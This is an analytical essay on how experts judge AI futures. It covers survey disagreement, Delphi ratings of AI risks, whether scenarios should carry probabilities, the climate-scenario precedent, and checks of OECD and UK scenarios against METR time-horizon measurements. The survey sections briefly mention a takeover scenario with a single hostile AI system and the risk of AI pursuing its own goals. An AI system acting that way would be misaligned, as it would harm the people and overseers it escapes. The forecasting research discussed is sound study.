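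The 96% is less striking than it looks, because six options that share 100% average less than 17% each. Even researchers in complete agreement would probably have given one of them 10% or less. But if they had all doubted the same scenario, its median would have been much lower than the others. The medians were similar, so different researchers doubted different scenarios.

Respondents' answers differed from the mean by 9 to 18 percentage points on average, depending on the scenario. The average difference would have been about 28 points if the respondents had split evenly into six camps, each certain of a different answer. For the scenario with a single hostile system, the closest of the five to a fast takeoff, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%.

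A rough calculation from the published figures gives an intraclass correlation of at most about 0.1, which means that around 90% or more of the variation came from people disagreeing about the same scenario. The respondents also weren't very confident in their own answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

This can't be compared directly with the coefficients for Uuk and colleagues' raters, who judged the quality of studies rather than the future. But it does mean critics shouldn't demand more agreement from plausibility scores than experts achieve with probabilities. Probabilities still make disagreement easier to identify, because two people who say 5% and 20% clearly disagree, whereas two people who give a scenario a 2 and a 4 out of 5 may only be using the scale differently.

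### Different wording, different dates

Answers can also depend on how a question is asked. The research group AI Impacts tests for this by randomly assigning respondents different versions of its questions. Its 2023 survey, which Grace and colleagues report, had 2,778 respondents.

The combined forecast gives even odds that machines will outperform people at every task by 2047 and in every occupation by 2116. The gap between the two dates was over 60 years in 2016, 2022 and 2023, though it should be small because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Other differences between the questions may explain some of the gap. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents to the question about occupations first answered questions about four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and were then asked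 to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated.

Grace and colleagues also varied the format of the question. They gave half the respondents a probability, such as 50%, and asked how many years it would take to reach it. They gave the other half a number of years and asked for the probability. For machines that can do every task, answers to the first format put a 50% chance 17 years away, while answers to the second put it 34 years away. That 17-year difference is larger than the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the combined forecast moved 13 years earlier during a period of unusually fast progress that included the launch of ChatGPT.

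According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, three versions of a question about existential risk all had median answers of 5% or 10% in 2023, but the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the wording. If 10% were the threshold for taking the risk seriously, the wording alone would determine whether a majority did so.

Respondents may disagree partly because they imagine different futures. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that the scenarios were unclear about what the AI could do and when. If one person imagines a slightly better chatbot and another a superintelligence, their answers can differ even if they agree about how plausible each future is. More detailed scenarios would reduce this problem, but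 detail also makes a story more persuasive than it should be.

The large number of respondents can give a false impression of agreement, because an average of thousands of answers can be very precise even if hardly anyone holds the average view. The range of uncertainty around the combined forecast was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, but Grace and colleagues warn that the larger sample caused this and that individual predictions had not converged.

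### Judging an argument for fast takeoff

Grace and colleagues' survey also included a question about takeoff that comes close to a plausibility judgement. Respondents read an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years, and they rated how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct". The median answer was "even chance" (41% to 60%).

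Other questions about takeoff got lower answers. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of human-level AI, and a 10% chance that AI would by then be vastly better than people in every profession. These answers are compatible with the answer about the argument, since the argument allows up to five years and doesn't require AI to be that good. But someone could report that AI researchers give a fast takeoff even odds if they saw only the question about the argument, or a 10% chance if they saw only the last question.

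The medians for these takeoff questions were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though timelines had become much shorter by the last survey. Coarse answer options may have hidden some change in views of the argument. The stable medians are also weak evidence of how consistent each person is, because the surveys drew separate samples. To measure individual consistency, researchers would have to ask the same judges again after a few weeks without much news. If many judges gave a fast takeoff a 2 the first time and a 4 the second, some of the apparent disagreement between judges would be noise.

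### Three rounds with 272 experts

Judges might agree more if they saw one another's reasons. One way to share these is the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 272 experts, who judged 24 AI risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the ratings, the other experts' comments and AI-written summaries of those comments.

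Feedback of this kind can remove disagreements caused by misread definitions. It may also lead people to join the majority without good reason, although anonymity should reduce the pressure to conform. Saeri and colleagues report the resulting judgements but not how their spread changed from round to round, so we can't tell whether the feedback narrowed it.

Even a comparison between rounds would be hard to interpret. The researchers prefilled each expert's earlier answers, which made it easy to leave them unchanged. Only 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds, and if those with unusual views were more likely to drop out, the spread of answers would shrink without anyone changing their mind.

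The experts still disagreed a good deal after the feedback. They rated how vulnerable different groups are to each risk, and reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Consensus meant that at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% (50% in the supplementary notes) were exactly on it.

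Some of the gap between 81% and 14% comes from the definition. If the median is at the top of the scale, about half of the answers must be there, but a median in the middle can have far fewer answers at that exact point because the rest can lie on either side.

Saeri and colleagues found that experts judging severity differed sharply over how likely catastrophic outcomes were, which included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the average expert gave catastrophe by 2030 a 21.5% chance if current practices continued. The 95% confidence interval, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes only the uncertainty in that average. About 120 experts had claimed relevant expertise, and with that many, an interval of this width implies a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points. This is larger than the average, so many answers must have been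 far from 21.5%.

The experts' top concerns varied too. When each expert chose up to three of the 24 risks, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists. If each expert had picked three risks at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5% of the lists on average.

The study didn't cover takeoff speeds or the arrival of human-level AI, but the causes of disagreement it identified probably apply to them too. Experts disagreed more about risks without precedent, such as AI pursuing its own goals, than about risks with past figures, such as cybercrime. Saeri and colleagues also distinguish disagreements about facts, which better evidence could settle, from disagreements about values, which it couldn't. Whether AI can speed up its own research is a question of fact, so measuring that speed-up might do more than another round of comments to bring judges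 of takeoff scenarios closer to agreement.

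## Should AI scenarios carry probabilities instead?

Hobbs and colleagues wrote four main AI futures for 2030 and GO-Science wrote five, and both groups declined to say how likely each one was. Critics think anyone who has to act on scenarios needs at least rough odds. This debate is much older than AI scenarios, and most arguments on either side have a reasonable reply.

### Arguments for leaving probabilities out

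The main argument against giving AI scenarios probabilities is that under deep uncertainty the numbers have no basis. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the chance of AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They listed ten necessary steps, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied them to get 0.4%. The judges of the essay contest they were entering had put the chance at roughly 10% to 45%. The 0.4% depends heavily on guesses. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave only 16% to one step, running such an AI for less than $25 an hour, and raising that figure to 80% would multiply the total by five. They concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds".

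But a probability can express a degree of belief, and because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders published all ten numbers, a reader can find the step they disagree with and change its number, which a bare verdict of "implausible" wouldn't allow. The lack of a basis for the numbers is a good reason to distrust the difference between 0.4% and 2%, but a weaker reason to refuse to say whether the chance is nearer 1% or 40%.

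Another difficulty is that scenarios often overlap or leave out possible futures, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%. GO-Science warns that its five scenarios are not mutually exclusive and that the real future will mix elements of all of them. Hobbs and colleagues say that their four don't cover every plausible course, and that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. Forecasters can instead assign probabilities to non-overlapping ranges of something measurable, such as the length of software task that AI can complete in mid-2030. The scenarios can then illustrate what life would be like in each range.

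Scenario writers also worry that readers will focus on the likeliest scenario and ignore the rest. If three scenarios get 45%, 30% and 25%, a ministry may plan only for the first, even though it probably won't happen. Leaving the numbers out doesn't remove this danger, because readers may instead focus on the most vivid scenario, the middle one or, as with *AI 2027*, the date in the title. Researchers could find out which mistake is more common by giving the numbers to a random half of the readers.

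Finally, the future depends on choices that the scenarios are supposed to inform. If a government reads that mass unemployment has a 60% chance and acts to prevent it, the 60% no longer applies. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that knowing an event has a 20% chance does little to help officials judge whether a given policy would change that chance. They recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate how events would unfold under different policies. GO-Science could have given these easily, since its scenarios already assume no new action by the UK government. The argument that choices shape the future is also weaker for readers with little control over the outcome. British ministers can influence how AI affects British jobs, but probably not how quickly American companies improve their models.

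### Arguments for giving them

Officials need to know roughly how likely a scenario is to decide whether to prepare for it. Suppose that preparing for a fast takeoff would cost £1 billion and prevent £10 billion of damage if one happened. The preparation pays for itself on average if the chance is above 10%. "Plausible" could mean 2% or 60%, so officials can't use it to decide whether to spend the money. If they decline because of the cost, they are acting as though the chance were below 10%, even if nobody has stated a probability.

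Defenders of plausibility reply that officials should look for policies that work tolerably well in every scenario, which doesn't require assigning probabilities. Sarma and colleagues recommend planning for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging "rather than debate precise probabilities", as defence planners do. This is sensible when preparations are cheap or useful in several futures, but it doesn't help much when the budget covers only some of the preparations. There must also be some likelihood below which nobody would prepare, so this approach still needs a rough probability.

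Readers will also supply their own probabilities if the authors give none. Someone who sees four scenarios described as plausible may well assign each a 25% chance. The defence of leaving probabilities out is that a reader's private guess doesn't carry the authority of a government or the OECD. But the authors have usually spent months on the evidence, so their guess should be better than that of a reader who has spent an hour on the report.

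The last argument is that people can score a probability afterwards. The usual method for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

A forecast from August 2026 shows how scoring a probability works. Lifland and colleagues each ran the same model of AI progress with different assumptions. Even the most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress at least 1.7-fold in November. They calculated that the speed-up had reached 1.7 after METR reported on progress at Anthropic. If the forecast was 4% and the calculation is right, the Brier score is (0.04 − 1)², or 0.92, which is close to the worst possible. If the speed-up was below 1.7, the score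 is 0.04², or 0.0016.

Forecasters can expect the best score, which is the lowest, by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 4% chance can expect an average score of 0.038 by reporting 4%, compared with 0.040 for reporting 0% and 0.064 for reporting 20%.

A single bad score proves little, because events with a 4% chance should happen about one time in 25. A fair test needs many forecasts, preferably about unrelated events, but AI forecasts are closely related. If AI research speeds up unexpectedly, dozens of them fail together.

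The outcome in this example is also uncertain. METR estimated a twofold speed-up at Anthropic but would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't tell whether the right score is 0.92 or 0.0016. Forecasters who want a usable score have to choose questions that public evidence can answer.

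A sceptic of scenario probabilities can argue that the 4% was worthless because it lasted less than three months, while a supporter can argue that having a number made the surprise obvious and forced a revision.

The supporter has the stronger argument, because someone who had only called such a speed-up "implausible" would have been just as wrong but could have argued about what the word meant. Lifland and colleagues now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Anyone can check that forecast in just over a year, whereas Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast may not be checkable until 2043.

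### The climate precedent

Climate researchers had the same dispute 25 years ago. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions. It treated them all as equally sound and gave them no probabilities. The IPCC's next assessment projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C between 1990 and 2100.

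The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is "dangerous" climate change?* (*Nature*, May 2001) that policymakers needed to know how likely the top of that range was, and that if the people who understood the scenarios didn't tell them, others would guess. Those guesses could differ widely. A reader who thought every value in the range equally likely would give warming above 4.5 °C a 30% chance, while one who thought the middle most likely, with the odds falling steadily to zero at each end, would give it 17%.

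Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in *Nature* that July. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated measurements, while history happens only once. Social and economic trends also depend on one another, so nobody can combine them freely. For example, low birth rates rarely go with high infant mortality. Grübler and Nakicenovic feared that experts' probabilities would replace uncertainty with false confidence.

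The point about dependence is correct, but it is a reason to estimate probabilities for combinations of trends rather than give none. The worry about false confidence is harder to answer. But Schneider was soon proved right about what readers would do. That same month, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper published a study in *Science* that treated the scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% range for warming of 1.7 to 4.9 °C. With equal weights, as with rescaled plausibility scores, the result depends on how many scenarios of each type the authors happened to write.

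A later dispute concerned RCP8.5, the highest of a new set of emissions pathways. Many studies used it as "business as usual", the path the world would follow without new climate policies. In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called this misleading, partly because the pathway required a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. They wanted researchers to treat it as an unlikely worst case and to attach likelihoods to scenarios. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied the same year that total emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of RCP8.5, and argued that this made it useful for planning to mid-century.

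Both sides could be right, because one was mainly judging coal use in 2100 and the other total emissions up to 2020. In 2021 the IPCC described the likelihood of such high emissions as low. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the scenarios for the next round of climate models, went further and judged that such emissions had become implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions.

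This precedent only partly applies to AI. Climate researchers had decades of emissions data and could watch the world diverge from RCP8.5 over many years. AI researchers have much shorter records, but they can check their scenarios against events within months.

### Can a plausibility verdict prove wrong?

Van Vuuren and colleagues wrote that very high emissions had *become* implausible, which leaves open whether it was a mistake to call them plausible earlier. Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi had argued in 2017 that scenarios with a large return to coal relied on outdated estimates of recoverable coal. If they were right, the earlier judgment was wrong from the start, but if the change was due to falling energy prices, the judgment was reasonable until prices fell.

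A verdict of "plausible" is wrong if the evidence available at the time ruled the scenario out or gave no reason to believe it, but not just because something else happened. A verdict of "implausible" is easier to show wrong, since the event may occur. A set of scenarios presented as the plausible range can also fail, if the actual future falls outside it. All these checks require a date and a measurable description, which many scenarios lack.

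### The OECD's four paths, 13 months later

The OECD's scenarios, based on evidence up to October 2025, include both plausibility and probability, because they give a time horizon for mid-2030, which is the length of task that AI can complete half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve to each AI system's results to predict its chance of success.

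In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's latest results on 20 November 2026. The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on largely software tasks, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

Hobbs and colleagues had started from 137 minutes, the horizon of the best model of August 2025, and a doubling time of seven months. Applying their rules for each scenario gives a figure for November 2026 to compare with METR's 27 hours:

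| Scenario | Implied horizon, November 2026 | OECD figure for mid-2030 | When METR's trend reaches the 2030 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Progress Stalls* | Under 5 hours | 4 hours | Already passed |
| *Progress Slows* | About 8 hours | 2 days | February 2027 |
| *Progress Continues* | About 10 hours | 24 days | March 2028 |
| *Progress Accelerates* | About 11 hours | Over a month | April 2028 or later |

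The measured horizon is more than twice as long as the fastest path implied. Hobbs and colleagues had called their rate of acceleration "relatively arbitrary" and noted that a faster one could bring the *Progress Accelerates* scenario forward to 2027.

The dates in the table depend on an unusual definition in the OECD's appendix, which counts every hour of a month, including nights, for a total of 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours. Its 24 days are therefore 576 hours of expert work, more than three months in a full-time job. But the text of *Progress Continues* describes professional tasks that would take a person roughly a month, which most readers would understand as about 160 working hours. On METR's trend, AI reaches 160 hours in about nine months, around August 2027. On either reading, AI reaches the level that the OECD placed in 2030 at least two years early.

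The comparison is inexact because, although both sets of figures use a 50% success rate, METR's new tasks are longer and harder than those behind the OECD's starting point. Going from METR's 12 hours in February 2026 to 27 hours nine months later would mean a doubling time of almost eight months, not 3.6, which shows the risk of combining results from different sets of tasks. Even at that slower pace, AI would reach 160 hours in mid-2028 and the OECD's 730-hour month around the end of 2029.

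The horizons are also uncertain. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. METR's latest result could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The lower figure is still three times what *Progress Stalls* allows.

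A 50% success rate is too low for many uses. Hobbs and colleagues estimate that horizons at 80% success are five to ten times shorter, which would reduce 27 hours to about 3 to 5 hours. The best model of August 2025 managed 26 minutes at 80%, and *Progress Stalls* allows at most twice the 2025 level, which would be 52 minutes. *Progress Stalls* therefore fails at 80% too, if the estimate holds for the new tasks.

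Real work may be much harder than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. This gap is a strong reason not to read 27 hours as the length of an office assignment that AI can take over. It doesn't make *Progress Stalls* plausible, because Hobbs and colleagues defined the stall with METR's kind of test, and AI has passed the limit on it.

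Progress has also been uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Someone defending a stall could cite one of the OECD's variants, in which agents improve at complex software work while general progress largely stops.

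For software, a plateau at the 2025 level is no longer plausible. One could still plausibly begin in 2027 or 2028, but it would leave AI far more capable than the OECD's stall scenario describes. The original verdict that the stall was plausible was defensible in October 2025, when the evidence didn't exclude a sudden stop. But it was a poor guide, because METR's results showed that AI had already passed the level the stall describes by the month the OECD published it.

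### The UK scenarios of 2023 and 2026

GO-Science's revision shows a similar change. The bottom of its 2023 range was systems that respond only when asked. By June 2026, about four years before the target date, GO-Science was describing a shift from passive chatbots to increasingly autonomous agents, so AI had already moved beyond the bottom of that range.

Part of the evidence for that shift overstates it. GO-Science cites a rise in METR's time horizon from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, or about seven and a half doublings. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nearly three of the seven and a half doublings fell in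 this easy stretch. The remaining doublings are enough to show that the 2023 range was too low.

In the 2026 set, even the slowest scenarios have AI writing nearly all code by 2030 and outperforming experts in software engineering. Because progress slows in them only after 2028, they are safer predictions than the OECD's stall scenario, but they are harder to test, since rapid progress in 2027 is compatible with all five scenarios.

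The two slow scenarios could still be ruled out early. In both, AI has not fully automated AI research by 2030, whereas Lifland and colleagues expect their "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027.

The fastest scenario, *Take-Off*, may also be too slow. In it, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance to something similar before 2028. Their model has just made a badly wrong prediction, so officials shouldn't simply adopt their odds. But a set of scenarios meant to stretch policymakers' assumptions should include a date that serious forecasters consider about as likely as not.

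### Ranges, evidence ratings and dated signs

Project teams can give a range instead of an exact percentage or no number at all. In the £1 billion example, an official who believes that a fast takeoff has a 15% to 40% chance can approve the spending without narrowing the range, because all of it lies above 10%. A range of 5% to 40% doesn't settle the decision, but it shows that more evidence could change it. But authors can protect themselves by making their ranges very wide. If they also give a single best estimate, others can score it.

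Another option is to publish a probability together with a rating of the evidence, as Glette-Iversen and colleagues recommend. The IPCC does something similar. Its authors use "likely" for a chance of at least 66% and can add a level of confidence based on the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. AI forecasters could use such a rating to warn readers that a forecast relies on one company's redacted records. Lohn's separate figures for belief and Dempster–Shafer plausibility serve a similar purpose but are less familiar.

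Both alternatives still require a probability. Authors who refuse to give one can instead tie each scenario to signs with dates attached, so readers can tell which future the world is moving towards. Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that should make planners revise any assumption of a late AGI: AI systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, and substantial automation of more than half of AI research.

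The wording of such signs affects when they appear. If "several weeks" means two 40-hour weeks and a 50% success rate is enough, METR's trend reaches the first sign around May 2027. If planners require 80% success, the OECD's rule of thumb moves the date to between January and May 2028. Planners should agree on the wording in advance so that they can act when the sign appears instead of arguing about whether it has.

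A project could also state what each scenario implies for the coming year. If METR's trend continues, the time horizon will be about 270 hours in November 2027. If the doubling time becomes twice as long, it will be about 86 hours. A result near 86 hours would favour the slower scenarios, without anyone having to assign them a probability.

Signs can become unusable, however. Kinniment and colleagues warn in their full title that the relevant capabilities are "getting harder to measure", and a test can't detect further progress once AI completes nearly all of the test's tasks. The share of AI research that AI has automated may be a better sign of a coming takeoff, but AI companies hold most of the data. Sarma and colleagues want the companies to measure this share in a standard way. Unless the companies also publish the results, governments may not see the sign until after takeoff has begun.
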